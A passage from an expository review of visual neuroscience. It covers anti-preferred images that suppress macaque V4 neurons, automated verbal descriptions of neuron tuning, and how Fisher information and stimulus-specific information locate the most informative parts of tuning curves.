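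Each electrode may have picked up several neurons, and summing the responses of one-tailed neurons makes the total less skewed. When the group summed the responses of highly skewed network units, they needed about 400 units to bring the skewness down to 0.87. An electrode probably records two or three neurons, and sums of three units had an average skewness of 1.87. The group also analysed V4 recordings with better isolated neurons. The median skewness was higher in these, at 1.38, but it fell to 0.85 among neurons that fired more than 15 spikes/s, a rate similar to that in the group's own data. Mixed signals are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although 0.87 may describe active V4 neurons better than V4 neurons in general.

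### Showing the predicted worst images to monkeys

Low skewness does not prove suppression. A neuron that fires at 20 spikes/s to a blank screen and at 30 to 50 spikes/s to images could have a symmetrical response distribution even though no image suppresses it. Gondur and colleagues therefore tested the lower tail directly. They used networks trained on earlier recordings to predict each neuron's responses to 500,000 natural images, then picked the ten images with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest (12 of each for the second monkey). In the next session, they showed the animal these images and about 750 random ones. Because the electrodes shift slightly between sessions, they matched each model to a recorded neuron by comparing predicted and actual responses to the random images.

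For the typical neuron, the median response to its predicted best images was at the 98.5th percentile of its responses to random images, and the median response to its predicted worst images was at the 5.5th percentile. The models were somewhat less accurate for the worst images, since the worst of half a million images should rank below nearly all of 750 random ones. Noise may explain part of the gap, because each recorded response was averaged over only a few presentations.

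The predicted worst images also evoked less firing than the grey screen that followed them. This rules out the group's initial expectation that the images would simply be featureless within the receptive field. A grey screen shown right after a suppressing image is an imperfect baseline, though, because neurons can briefly fire more when suppression ends, which would exaggerate the difference.

The anti-preferred images synthesized using the models were as varied and specific as the preferred ones. Nonspecific gain control is hard to reconcile with this variety, because it should give most neurons similar worst images. In 130 neurons, synthetic and natural preferred images evoked similar responses, but synthetic anti-preferred images suppressed firing significantly less than natural ones did. A search that starts from noise and minimizes a model's output may therefore understate how far a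 real neuron can be suppressed.

### What the lower end adds to an estimate of tuning

The images that evoke a neuron's weakest responses might reveal little about how it responds to other images. To test this, Gondur and colleagues used their V4 models as stand-ins for neurons and trained new networks to imitate them from limited sets of images. Each set held images with the highest responses, images with the lowest, half of each, images with responses near the median, or images chosen at random. They replaced a tenth of each set chosen by response with random images, and tested all the networks on new random images.

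With fewer than about 5,000 training images, the sets that combined both ends gave the best predictions. Sets from only one end or from the middle did worse than random images. Choosing the extremes from a million images instead of 500,000 improved the predictions further, but synthetic extremes did badly, probably because they were too unlike natural images and too similar to one another. With large enough training sets, random images gave the best predictions.

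A straight-line fit shows why measuring at both ends helps at first. Suppose the response is a + sx, where x runs from −1 to 1, and every measurement has the same noise. Taking half the measurements at each end gives the estimate of the slope s a third of the variance it would have if they were spread evenly over the range. If all the measurements come from the top end, s cannot be estimated. But measurements from the two ends cannot show whether the response curves in between, and with enough data, any such curvature becomes the main source of error.

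This reasoning applies to any unit with a wide range of responses, whether or not a specific feature suppresses it. Gondur and colleagues found the same benefit in ResNet50 units after the ReLU, even when they raised the threshold so far that 95 per cent of images evoked no response. The lowest-ranked images for such a unit are just images it doesn't respond to. In the group's example, a network trained only on the images that most excite a dog detector might learn to tell breeds apart without learning that cats and aeroplanes evoke no response. The training experiment therefore shows that weak responses are worth measuring, but the recordings are better evidence that V4 neurons have anti-preferred features.

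### People predicting a neuron's responses

Gondur and colleagues also asked whether people could use a neuron's preferred and anti-preferred images to predict its responses. Volunteer scientists saw two images and chose the one they thought would evoke the larger response from a V4 model neuron. They made 100 choices for each neuron and learned after each choice whether they were right. Before starting, they saw 36 of the neuron's preferred images, 36 anti-preferred images, 18 of each, or none.

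Accuracy averaged 80.5 per cent, against 50 for guessing. People did best after seeing both preferred and anti-preferred images. After seeing only preferred images, they did about as well as after seeing none, so 36 near-optimal images added little to what they could learn from feedback alone. But for ten units from a middle layer of ResNet50, preferred images alone helped as much as a mixture, and anti-preferred images alone made people less accurate. One would expect this if images at the bottom of a network unit's range contained nothing that people could recognize.

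The comparison covers ten model neurons and ten network units, and the models always respond the same way to the same image. In a pilot with real V4 responses, people couldn't find a pattern because the recordings were too noisy and probably included too few images. The experiment shows that people can understand what the models have learned about both ends of the response range, but not whether they could predict a living neuron's response to a single flash of an image.

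### Whether the best image predicts the worst

In the four-unit example, the raised unit's anti-preferred stimulus is its optimal stimulus with light and dark swapped. If V4 neurons followed a similar rule, we could infer a good deal about what suppresses them from their optimal stimuli.

Gondur and colleagues tested whether a V4 model neuron's preferred images predict its anti-preferred images. For each neuron, they found the neurons with the most similar preferred images and those with the most similar anti-preferred images, then counted how many were in both groups. They first tried this on simulated V1 neurons whose worst orientation was always at right angles to the best. The two groups overlapped strongly, and the overlap collapsed when the researchers shuffled which worst orientation went with which best one. Among the V4 models, the overlap was small even before shuffling, and shuffling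 hardly changed it. Two V4 neurons that share a preferred feature will therefore probably have different anti-preferred features.

The images at the two ends also did not differ consistently across neurons. The group compared 34 image properties, including brightness, contrast, colour and the presence of curves. Individual neurons showed large differences, but on average each property was about as likely to excite a neuron as to suppress it. Even contrast differed little, although higher contrast generally makes visual neurons fire more.

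The finding of no relationship is tentative. The test included only 219 models, so a neuron's nearest neighbours may not have been very near, and the test could have missed a real pairing rule. A second measure of image similarity gave much the same result, but Gondur and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample could change it. Their finding is compatible with Karantzas and colleagues' result that features that excite one neuron often suppress others, because neurons could share a set of features and still pair them unpredictably.

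### One neuron in place of two

A neuron whose rate can rise above or fall below its baseline can partly replace two neurons whose rates can only rise. With the same drives of +30, 0 and −30 spikes/s, a single unit with a baseline of 30 responds at 60, 30 and 0, so its rate distinguishes all three. With a baseline of zero, it would take two units of opposite preference, one firing at 30, 0 and 0 and the other at 0, 0 and 30. The pair spends less energy on spikes, however. If the three drives are equally common, it fires 20 spikes/s in total on average, while the single unit fires 30.

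Gondur and colleagues trained a network to name the object in a photograph from the responses of their V4 models. The models were either intact or cut off at a threshold, which left only the upper tail of their responses. Matching the accuracy of the intact models took about 2.5 times as many cut-off ones. The researchers conclude that anti-preferred features effectively double the number of features a V4 population can be selective for.

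Cutting off half of any graded signal loses information, so some saving was inevitable. For ResNet50 units before their ReLU, whose values can be positive or negative, the ratio was only 1.6, so the lower tails of the V4 models seem to have contained more information about objects. The figure of 2.5 still describes models doing one task, and it does not account for the energy used by the extra spikes. Nobody has shown that later areas of the brain use the lower tail in this way.

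### Circuits that could produce the suppression

The simplest circuit would combine excitation from neurons tuned to one feature with inhibition from neurons tuned to another. Gondur and colleagues found indirect support for this idea when they predicted V4 responses as weighted sums of ResNet50 activity. Activity after the ReLU predicted the responses better than activity before it, even though the earlier activity also includes the negative values that the ReLU removes.

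They attribute this to the values before the ReLU, which tie each unit's preferred feature to one anti-preferred feature, usually the wrong one for a given V4 neuron. After the ReLU, each unit signals only its preferred feature, so the fit can pair any two features by giving one unit a positive weight and the other a negative weight. A cortical neuron could be wired the same way, with inputs from one-tailed neurons. Gondur and colleagues suggest that it might also combine and threshold signals within its own dendrites, the branches that receive its input.

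It is less clear whether inhibition is selective enough for this. Burg and colleagues describe mouse studies in which one common type of inhibitory cell connects to most of its excitatory neighbours but most strongly inhibits those that share its visual preferences. This wiring is selective, but it would mainly reduce a neuron's response to its own preferred feature. Inhibitory cells could give V4 neurons unrelated anti-preferred features only if they targeted neurons with preferences different from their own, or were driven by excitatory cells with different preferences.

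Subtractive and divisive inhibition also affect responses differently. In *Inhibition benefits neural system identification*, models of visual neurons with divisive inhibition showed cross-orientation suppression, while in an example neuron from the model with subtractive inhibition, adding stripes at right angles to the preferred ones increased the response. Subtraction, as in max(0, b + drive), still describes a distinct anti-preferred feature more naturally than division does. A neuron may well receive both kinds of inhibition. Spike counts from electrodes outside the cell cannot distinguish active inhibition from a loss of excitation, because either would lower the count below baseline.

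### Describing both ends in words

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of descriptions of what excites and suppresses a neuron, using digital twins of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaques. For each neuron, they took the 15 photographs, out of 1.2 million, with the highest predicted responses. For neurons with a skewness below 2, they also took the 15 with the lowest. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned each photograph in detail, then condensed each set of 15 captions into a short description of what they had in common.

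The descriptions of V1 neurons were mostly about the orientation, width and contrast of edges, which physiologists already knew to be important in V1. The descriptions of V4 neurons combined shape, colour and texture. For example, one V4 neuron preferred round, glossy, eye-like forms with a bright highlight.

To test a description, Lad and colleagues had Gemini turn it into 15 prompts for an image generator. They rotated, shifted and resized the resulting images to suit the neuron, then used the twin to predict the neuron's responses. A description passed if at least one of its images had a predicted response in the top 5 per cent of those to photographs or, for suppression, the bottom 5 per cent. For comparison, they adjusted random photographs in the same way.

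| Share of neurons reaching the target | From descriptions | From random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, top 5 per cent | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, bottom 5 per cent | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, top 5 per cent | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, bottom 5 per cent | 56.6% | 23.5% |

Verbal descriptions worked as well for suppression as for excitation in V4, but in V1 they failed to capture what suppresses about 43 per cent of the neurons tested. Lad and colleagues suggest that an image can fail to suit a V1 neuron in many ways, which a single description merges into one. They also suggest that language and image generators handle exact orientations and stripe widths poorly. The second explanation seems weaker, because the same problem should have affected the images meant to excite V1 neurons, and those succeeded for nearly every neuron.

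The descriptions also lost information about how neurons relate to one another. Lad and colleagues measured how similar each pair of neurons was in two ways, by the activity their preferred images evoked across the population and by the wording of their descriptions. The two measures correlated at only 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. When an image-recognition network was used to compare the preferred images themselves, their similarity correlated with the neural measure at 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1.

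No monkey saw the generated images, so all the success rates depend on the twins' predictions. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin also learned from overlapping sets of pictures, and may agree with one another more than with a real neuron. The random photographs control for part of this, but not for the possibility that the descriptions would fail on other kinds of image, such as drawings or scientific pictures. Each description only had to produce an image at one end of the range, so passing the test does not show that someone could use it to predict the neuron's response to an ordinary photograph, as Gondur's volunteers had to do.

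## Why the flanks of a tuning curve separate similar stimuli best

A unit's best and worst stimuli produce its highest and lowest responses. But to tell two similar stimuli apart, an animal needs units that respond differently to them, and a unit's response changes fastest somewhere between those extremes.

Suppose a neuron has the tuning curve f(θ), where θ is the orientation of a bar, and an observer counts its spikes for T seconds. The mean count is T·f(θ). Turning the bar by a small angle dθ shifts the mean count by T·f′(θ)·dθ, where f′(θ) is the slope of the curve. The shift is only useful if it stands out against the scatter of the counts from one presentation to the next. If the variance of the count again equals its mean, as in a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is √(T·f(θ)). Dividing the shift by the scatter gives d′, the standard measure of how well an observer can tell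 the two stimuli apart:

d′ = T·|f′(θ)|·dθ / √(T·f(θ)) = dθ·√I(θ), where I(θ) = T·f′(θ)²/f(θ).

I(θ) is the Fisher information for Poisson spiking. If we set the threshold at d′ = 1, the smallest detectable difference is 1/√I(θ). At that threshold, an ideal observer who sees both stimuli once and has to say which was which is right 76 per cent of the time.

A more general definition of Fisher information covers other kinds of noise. If p(n|θ) is the probability of counting n spikes when the stimulus is θ, then I(θ) is the average of (∂ ln p/∂θ)² over all counts. For Poisson counts, the derivative is (f′/f)·(n − T·f). The average of (n − T·f)² is the variance, T·f, so the result is again T·f′²/f. For noise with a variance of 1 at every response level, *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) gives the simpler formula I = f′².

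No unbiased estimate of θ (one that is right on average) can have a variance below 1/I, the reciprocal of the Fisher information (Dayan and Abbott, 2001, *Theoretical Neuroscience*). A biased estimate can sometimes have a lower variance.

### The most informative point on a bell-shaped curve

For a Gaussian curve with peak A, width σ and no baseline, the slope at a distance x from the optimum is −(x/σ²)·f. The Fisher information is therefore

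I = T·A·(x²/σ⁴)·exp(−x²/2σ²).

It is zero at the peak, where x = 0, and it shrinks towards zero far from the peak, where the cell stops firing. Setting its derivative to zero gives x² = 2σ², so the maximum lies at √2·σ, or about 1.41σ, on either side of the peak. The tuning curve itself is steepest at σ. The table gives values for a cell with a peak of 50 spikes/s, a σ of 20 degrees and a counting time of half a second.

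| Distance from optimum | Mean count | Standard deviation | Change in mean count per degree | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 25 | 5.0 | 0 | none to first order |
| 5° | 24.2 | 4.9 | 0.30 | 16° |
| 20° | 15.2 | 3.9 | 0.76 | 5.1° |
| 28° | 9.4 | 3.1 | 0.66 | 4.7° |
| 40° | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.34 | 5.4° |
| 60° | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 13° |

Between 20 and 28 degrees from the optimum, the slope falls, but the noise falls by more. A one-degree turn changes the firing rate by 5 per cent at 20 degrees, 7 per cent at 28 and 10 per cent at 40, so each spike is more informative further from the optimum, but the cell fires fewer of them. The best compromise is at √2·σ, where the cell fires at 37 per cent of its peak rate. The exact position matters little, since the threshold stays within a fifth of its best value from 17 to 41 degrees.

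The formula includes only the part of the response change that is proportional to dθ, which is zero at the peak. A 5-degree turn away from the peak lowers the mean count from 25 to 24.2, a d′ of 0.15, while the same turn near 28 degrees gives a d′ of about 1.1. A turn of 13 degrees from the peak would reach d′ = 1, but one could not tell from the count which way the bar had turned. The 16-degree threshold in the table is also unreliable, because the slope changes a lot over such a long step. Turning the bar 9 degrees further from the optimum would be enough to reach d′ = 1, while turning it back over the peak would take 19 degrees.

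Background firing moves the maximum toward the optimum, because it adds noise without adding slope and reduces precision most where the cell responds weakly to the stimulus. Adding 5 spikes/s to the example cell's response at every orientation moves the maximum from 28 to 26 degrees and raises the threshold there to 5.2 degrees. At 60 degrees from the optimum, the threshold rises from 13 to 40 degrees. Adding 25 spikes/s moves the maximum to 23 degrees. With a very high background rate, the noise is almost the same at every orientation and the maximum approaches the steepest point of the curve, at σ. A caption in Dayan and Abbott's textbook places the maximum at the steepest point even for Poisson spikes without a baseline, but the formula in the same chapter gives √2·σ.

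Teng and Levy (2013), in *Where are the most informative neurons?*, also found that the best position for fine discrimination usually lies beyond the steepest point. They modelled two competing neurons, or pools of neurons, in tasks that ranged from fine to coarse, and the best position varied from the peak to 1.4 tuning widths away. They then simulated 620 neurons discriminating motion directions 3 degrees either side of a reference. The neurons' tuning widths varied widely around an average of 47 degrees. Performance peaked weakly at about 70 degrees from a neuron's preferred direction, and the data were very scattered. Dividing each neuron's distance by its own tuning width removed much of the scatter. An experimenter who pools neurons without measuring their widths could therefore miss the advantage of the flanks.

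Units with ramp-shaped tuning curves also have a most informative point. For an S-shaped (logistic) curve with no baseline and Poisson noise, Fisher information is greatest where the response is a third of its maximum, somewhat below the steepest point, which is at half the maximum. The stimulus that evokes the largest response is again poor for fine judgements, because the curve has levelled off there.

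### Adding up a population

The example cell fires equally to bars turned 28 degrees clockwise and anticlockwise from its optimum. Fisher information ignores this confusion because it concerns only nearby stimuli, but other neurons can resolve it. If the neurons' noise is independent, their Fisher information adds up:

I(θ) = T·Σ fₐ′(θ)²/fₐ(θ),

where the sum runs over all neurons a.

Suppose 18 cells like the example cell cover every orientation, with their optima spaced 10 degrees apart. Their combined threshold is 1.8 degrees. When the bar is at one cell's optimum, that cell fires more than any other but adds nothing to the summed information. The three cells with optima within 10 degrees of the bar fire 55 per cent of the spikes but supply 9 per cent of the information, while the six with optima 20 to 40 degrees away fire 43 per cent of the spikes and supply 75 per cent of the information.

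An observer can extract this information with a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates. *Inference and Computation with Population Codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2003) describes a rule that gives each neuron's rate the weight f′/f at the orientation in question. The sign of the total indicates which way the bar has turned. Neurons tuned to one side of that orientation have positive weights, those tuned to the other side have negative weights, and the neuron tuned to the orientation itself has a weight of zero. The paper credits the rule to several earlier works, including *Simple models for reading neuronal population codes* (1993), in which Seung and Sompolinsky trained simple networks to discriminate around one direction and tested them on others. The networks did worse away from the trained direction but improved again at an intermediate angle, a pattern experimenters can look for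 in people.

For Gaussian curves with no baseline, the weight keeps growing with the distance between a neuron's optimum and the stimulus. This makes sense if the neuron never fires without cause, since even one spike would then be strong evidence. But Dayan and Abbott point out that a single stray spike from a neuron tuned to a distant value would cause a large error in a maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses the same logic. With 5 spikes/s of background firing, the weights in the example rise until the neuron's optimum is 35 degrees from the stimulus, then fall.

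Crickets have a population of this kind with only four neurons. The neurons signal the direction of a weak air current, which may come from an approaching predator. Their tuning curves have the same shape as the half-wave unit in the four-unit example, with peaks of about 40 spikes/s and preferred directions 90 degrees apart. In simulations that Dayan and Abbott reproduce, with response averages and variability matched to recordings, the error in decoding the wind's direction was about 6 degrees but dipped at each neuron's preferred direction. The dip came from the neuron's two neighbours rather than from the neuron at its peak, because the neighbours are just beginning to fire at that direction and their curves are steepest there.

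Pouget, Dayan and Zemel decoded the same system with pure Poisson noise, and the error at these directions fell to zero. This is an artefact of the noise model, in which a neuron with a mean of zero also has a variance of zero. Measuring the variance avoids the problem. For example, *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding* divides each macaque V1 neuron's squared slope by a variance fitted to its responses and adds up the results.

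Background firing usually removes a larger share of a population's information than of the best-placed neuron's. A formula by May and Solomon (2015), in *Connecting psychophysical performance to neuronal response properties I*, implies that a background rate one tenth of the peak increase in firing removes about a third of the population's information. The example cell loses only a fifth of its information at its best point. The neurons tuned furthest from the stimulus lose the largest share, because their responses to it are small compared with the background.

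### Tuning width and the number of features

If Gaussian tuning curves with no baseline cover the stimulus range densely, with ρ neurons per degree, the sum is close to

I = √(2π)·ρ·A·T/σ.

Narrowing the curves makes them steeper, so each responding neuron's information scales as 1/σ², but the number of responding neurons shrinks in proportion to σ. The steepness has the larger effect, so halving σ from 20 to 10 degrees in the 18-cell population doubles the information and lowers the threshold from 1.8 to 1.3 degrees.

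This changes when neurons are tuned to several features at once. If their tuning curves have the same width σ for each of D features, the number of neurons that respond to a given stimulus is proportional to σᴰ, so the information about each feature is proportional to σᴰ⁻². Halving the width doubles the information when D is 1, makes no difference when D is 2, halves it when D is 3, and divides it by 256 when D is 10. *Neuronal Tuning* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 1999) derives this rule without assuming a particular shape of tuning curve or distribution of spikes, and allows for some correlated noise. *How Do Neurons Look at the World?* (Solla, 2006) concludes that only extremely specialized neurons benefit from narrow tuning.

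The comparison holds the number of neurons and their peak rates fixed, so broader tuning produces more spikes. The total spike count is proportional to σᴰ, so the average information per spike is proportional to 1/σ², however many features there are. Broad tuning can be more precise when there are many features because more neurons fire, but each spike carries less information. Narrow tuning may therefore still be better if energy is the main constraint.

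The formula also implies that, with three or more features, tuning should be as broad as possible. That cannot hold for a finite range of stimuli, because a curve much wider than the range would be almost flat across it. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, assumed a finite range and found that narrower tuning improved accuracy for one or two features, but that there was a best width for three or more.

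The best tuning width also depends on how different the stimuli are. Kang, Shapley and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Information tuning of populations of neurons in primary visual cortex*, calculated that the best width increases linearly with the difference in orientation the animal has to detect. They applied their theory to 490 neurons in macaque V1 and found that a significant fraction had tuning well suited to large differences. Fisher information favours the narrowest tuning for a single feature because it only measures how well very small differences can be discriminated.

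### Noise that neurons share

Simply adding up the neurons' information assumes that their noise is independent. Neurons that share inputs tend to fire more than average on the same presentations. If **f**′ lists the neurons' slopes and C is the covariance matrix of their responses, the information available to a weighted sum is

I = **f**′ᵀC⁻¹**f**′.

The effect of correlated noise on the information two neurons carry depends on the slopes of their tuning curves. Suppose the curves are equally steep, the neurons have equal variance, and their noise has a correlation of 0.2. If the stimulus is on the same side of both neurons' optima, their responses rise and fall together as it changes, and the pair has 17 per cent less information than it would with independent noise. If the stimulus lies between their optima, one response rises as the other falls. Subtracting one response from the other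 then cancels some of the shared noise, and the pair has 25 per cent more information than it would with independent noise.

A neuron at its peak adds no information if its noise is independent of other neurons' noise, but it can add some if they share noise. Its mean response there does not change with the stimulus, but its fluctuations reveal some of the noise in the other neurons. If its noise has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise of a neuron on its flank, and both have equal variance, the pair carries a third more information than the flank neuron alone.

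The most harmful noise is the kind that looks just like a change in the stimulus. Suppose the input to the whole population fluctuates as if the bar were jittering with a variance ε. If I₀ is the information without the jitter, then

1/I = 1/I₀ + ε.

Adding neurons cannot bring the threshold below √ε. With a jitter of 1 degree, the threshold of the 18-cell population rises only from 1.8 to 2.0 degrees. With 1,800 cells, it rises from 0.18 to 1.02 degrees, so most of the benefit of the extra cells disappears. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) reports signs of such information-limiting noise in how hundreds of simultaneously recorded neurons encoded the direction of a moving visual stimulus.

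Other shared fluctuations do less harm. In May and Solomon's model, all the neurons' firing rates are multiplied by a common, fluctuating factor, the gain. This makes the population's pattern of activity taller or shorter without moving its peak. The precision is multiplied by 1 minus the variance of the gain, so a gain with a standard deviation of 0.3 reduces precision by only 9 per cent. The formula assumes that the observer knows the gain on each presentation, but in simulations with Gaussian tuning, observers without this knowledge performed almost as well.

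The pattern of shared noise can change with experience. Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, recorded V4 neurons over weeks while two monkeys learned to distinguish orientations 90 degrees apart in noisy images. They calculated the neurons' Fisher information from the actual responses and again after shuffling the trials to remove the correlations. The two values were almost the same early in training. By the end, each neuron shared roughly half of its information with the other recorded neurons, so summing the information in each neuron would have overstated the total.

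Even as this redundancy grew, the information in the actual responses generally increased with learning. Individual neurons gained information faster than the population did. The average correlation between neurons did not change systematically, so it would not have revealed the effect. Redundancy was also generally lower when the trained monkeys viewed the images passively on the same day. Liu and colleagues attribute the sharing to feedback during the task. Because the monkeys discriminated very different orientations, the experiment is better evidence about shared noise than about the advantage of the flanks.

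Pouget and colleagues (1999) concluded in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves* that whether narrow or wide curves are better depends on the covariance of the noise across neurons, so there is no general answer. The connections that sharpen a neuron's tuning are also likely to change how its noise correlates with that of its neighbours. Even if these connections make the curves steeper, the circuit cannot add information about the stimulus that its inputs lack.

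### Too few neurons or too few spikes

Fisher information sets a limit on how precise an estimate can be, but even the best observer may not reach it. May and Solomon found that simulated maximum-likelihood observers came very close to the limit when they had a reasonable number of neurons or spikes. With few of either, the threshold calculated from Fisher information can be too large for the calculation to be valid. The lowest threshold calculated this way for one Gaussian neuron is 1.17σ/√N, where N is the mean spike count at the peak. If the example cell has half a second to fire, N is 25 and the threshold is 4.7 degrees. If it has 20 milliseconds, N is 1 and the threshold is 23 degrees. The calculation assumes that the slope is nearly constant over the threshold distance, but the slope changes greatly over 23 degrees. In 20 milliseconds, even at the stimulus where its Fisher information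 is highest, the cell would fire no spikes on 69 per cent of presentations.

With so few spikes, the variance of the errors also no longer describes them adequately. Bays (2016), in *A signature of neural coding at human perceptual limits*, showed that even an optimal observer's errors then deviate from a normal distribution in characteristic ways. People's errors followed the same pattern when they judged the orientation of barely visible, low-contrast stimuli.

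*The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* (Yarrow and Seriès, 2015) concludes that Fisher information correctly identifies the stimulus a neuron encodes best when the population is large or when the task involves similar stimuli. For small populations with very variable responses, stimulus-specific information, a different measure, places the best-encoded stimulus at the peak of the tuning curve.

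## When the peak is the most informative part

Fisher information measures how well a response distinguishes a stimulus from very similar ones. But an animal may first need to make a coarser distinction, such as whether a bar is anywhere near vertical, and a unit's strongest responses can be the most useful for that. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) uses a measure that covers both fine and coarse distinctions.

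Imagine an observer who knows how often each stimulus θ occurs but not which one is present. The observer's uncertainty is the entropy

H[Θ] = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ),

which is 4 bits for 16 equally common stimuli. A response r makes some stimuli more probable than others and leaves an entropy of H[Θ|r]. The specific information of the response is the reduction in entropy,

i(r) = H[Θ] − H[Θ|r].

It is high for a response that only a few stimuli can evoke and low for one that almost any stimulus can evoke. The stimulus-specific information (SSI) is the average specific information of the responses to one stimulus,

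SSI(θ) = Σ p(r|θ)·i(r),

where the sum runs over all responses. The stimulus with the highest SSI is the unit's best-encoded stimulus.

Suppose 16 orientations are equally common. A unit fires three spikes to each of the four orientations around its optimum, two to the next orientation on each side, one to the orientation after that on each side, and none to the other eight. Without noise, a count of three leaves four possible orientations, so it carries 4 − 2 = 2 bits. A count of two leaves only two, one on each side of the optimum, so it carries 3 bits. Now suppose noise adds a spike on a third of presentations and removes one on another third, except that the count cannot fall below zero.

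| Orientations | Count without noise | SSI without noise | SSI with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the optimum (4) | 3 | 2.0 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Upper flanks (2) | 2 | 3.0 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Lower flanks (2) | 1 | 3.0 bits | 0.7 bits |
| Background (8) | 0 | 1.0 bits | 0.6 bits |

The noise removes more than two thirds of the information about the flanks but only a quarter of the information about the peak. The peak loses less because it sometimes produces a count of four, which only the four orientations around the optimum can produce. That count still carries 2 bits, while a count of one could come from 12 of the 16 orientations and carries only 0.4 bits. In general, a middling response may be a weak one raised by noise or a strong one lowered by it, but a very high response was almost certainly strong before the noise was added.

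### From the flank to the peak as noise grows

Butts and Goldman first calculated the SSI for a model neuron with a Gaussian tuning curve and a σ of 30 degrees. They added noise with a standard deviation of A·(0.048 + 0.052f), where f is the mean response as a share of its maximum and A sets the noise level. In the low-noise case, A was 0.5, so the standard deviation at the peak was 5 per cent of the peak rate.

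The best-encoded stimuli were then 37 degrees either side of the optimum, where the neuron fires at 47 per cent of its maximum. As with Poisson spikes, the slope divided by the noise is greatest a little beyond the steepest point. Here that is also 37 degrees from the optimum, so the SSI and Fisher information are highest for the same stimuli.

The SSI had a third, smaller peak at the optimum itself, where the slope is zero. Inman (2006), in *Tuning in to How Neurons Distinguish between Stimuli*, compared the graph to Batman's head, with two sharp ears and a bump between them. The bump comes from firing rates above the highest point of the tuning curve. These rates carry more specific information than any others, even at low noise, because they occur only when noise raises a rate that is already high. But about half of the responses to the optimum fall below that point, and stimuli slightly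 to either side could also have evoked those responses.

When Butts and Goldman quadrupled the noise, the SSI was highest at the optimum. Stimuli along the flanks now evoked heavily overlapping rates, while more of the responses to the optimum rose clearly above the top of the curve. Low rates were the least noisy but still uninformative, because any stimulus in the flat part of the curve could produce them. The same shift from flank to peak occurred with Poisson spikes, when only the background noise changed, and with two other measures of information.

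Butts and Goldman took average values from Kang and colleagues' recordings in macaque V1 to see where real neurons might fall. These gave a σ of 22 degrees, a baseline of 16 per cent of the peak, and a mean of 39 spikes at the peak, with Poisson noise. A neuron with these values was most informative about its optimum. A neuron that fired three times as many spikes was most informative close to the steepest part of its curve, but nearly as informative at its optimum. With Poisson noise, tripling the count reduces the noise relative to the response by a factor of 1.7, whether the extra spikes come from a higher rate or a longer counting time. The typical V1 neuron in these data is therefore on the peak side of the transition, but not far from it, at least when an observer can use only that neuron's response.

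### What one neuron adds to the others

An observer with access to other neurons may already have much of the information that one neuron provides. Butts and Goldman therefore also calculated the marginal SSI, which is the SSI of the whole population minus its SSI without that neuron. Yarrow and Seriès explain the two measures by imagining a population built up one neuron at a time. The first neuron contributes its full SSI, and the last contributes only its marginal SSI. If the neurons' information overlaps, these two values are the upper and lower limits on what a neuron adds.

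Butts and Goldman applied both measures to the cricket's four wind neurons. They modelled each tuning curve as a cosine that reaches zero 82 degrees from the preferred direction. At the noise level physiologists had measured, a single neuron was most informative about winds 67 degrees from its preferred direction, where it fires at 29 per cent of its maximum. Increasing the noise changed this result, but the noise had to be higher to change it when the other three neurons were present.

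| Noise | Best-encoded direction, neuron alone | Direction to which it adds most, with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | Flank, 67° from the peak | Flank |
| Three times as large | Peak | Where neighbouring curves cross, 45° from the peak |
| Five times as large | Peak | Peak |

At five times the measured noise, the standard deviation at the peak is half the peak rate. Butts and Goldman suggest that responses might be noisier in less ideal winds than in the laboratory, but they had no recordings to show how much. Even at the highest noise level, the population best encoded the directions halfway between the neurons' preferred directions, where two neurons respond together. So the direction a population encodes best can differ from the directions where its individual neurons contribute most.

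This calculation was practical for only about four neurons, because each added neuron multiplies the number of possible response combinations. *Analysing the Information Contributions and Anatomical Arrangement of Neurons in Population Codes* (Yarrow, 2014) estimated the SSI for up to 256 neurons by randomly sampling those combinations. In populations of more than about 50, each neuron added the most information about stimuli on the flanks of its tuning curve, even when spikes were counted for only 10 to 30 milliseconds. In smaller populations, which stimuli a neuron was most informative about depended on the noise, the counting time and the background firing.

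Background firing had a surprisingly large effect on how long spikes had to be counted before the flanks became more informative than the peak. Yarrow simulated four neurons with Poisson noise, whose tuned responses rose 50 spikes/s above the background. The required counting time was about 33 milliseconds with no background firing and about 285 milliseconds with a background of only 5 spikes/s. Shared noise mattered less. It slightly favoured the flanks when all neurons shared it equally, and slightly favoured the peak when mainly similar neurons shared it.

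These results also imply that a neuron's contribution can change while a stimulus is still present. In a small population, the neuron may at first add the most information about stimuli at its optimum, then add more about stimuli on the flanks of its tuning curve as spikes accumulate.

### Tasks with only two stimuli

In these calculations, the stimulus could be any orientation or direction. Many experiments use only two, and the animal has to report which one it saw. Butts and Goldman modelled such tasks by giving two stimuli a probability of one half each and all others zero.

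The 30-degree neuron was most informative about stimuli 6 degrees apart when they fell on one of its flanks. For opposite directions, 180 degrees apart, it was most informative when one stimulus fell at its peak. The other stimulus then fell in the flat part of the tuning curve, so the two responses differed as much as possible. Both results held even when the noise was 16 times the low-noise level. Noise cannot shift the balance between fine and coarse discrimination here because each task involves only one of them.

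Butts and Goldman think earlier studies did not find the transition because they measured how well a neuron separates two stimuli. Such measures, including the Chernoff distance that Kang and colleagues used to study tuning width, leave out the competition between fine and coarse distinctions that arises when many stimuli are possible.

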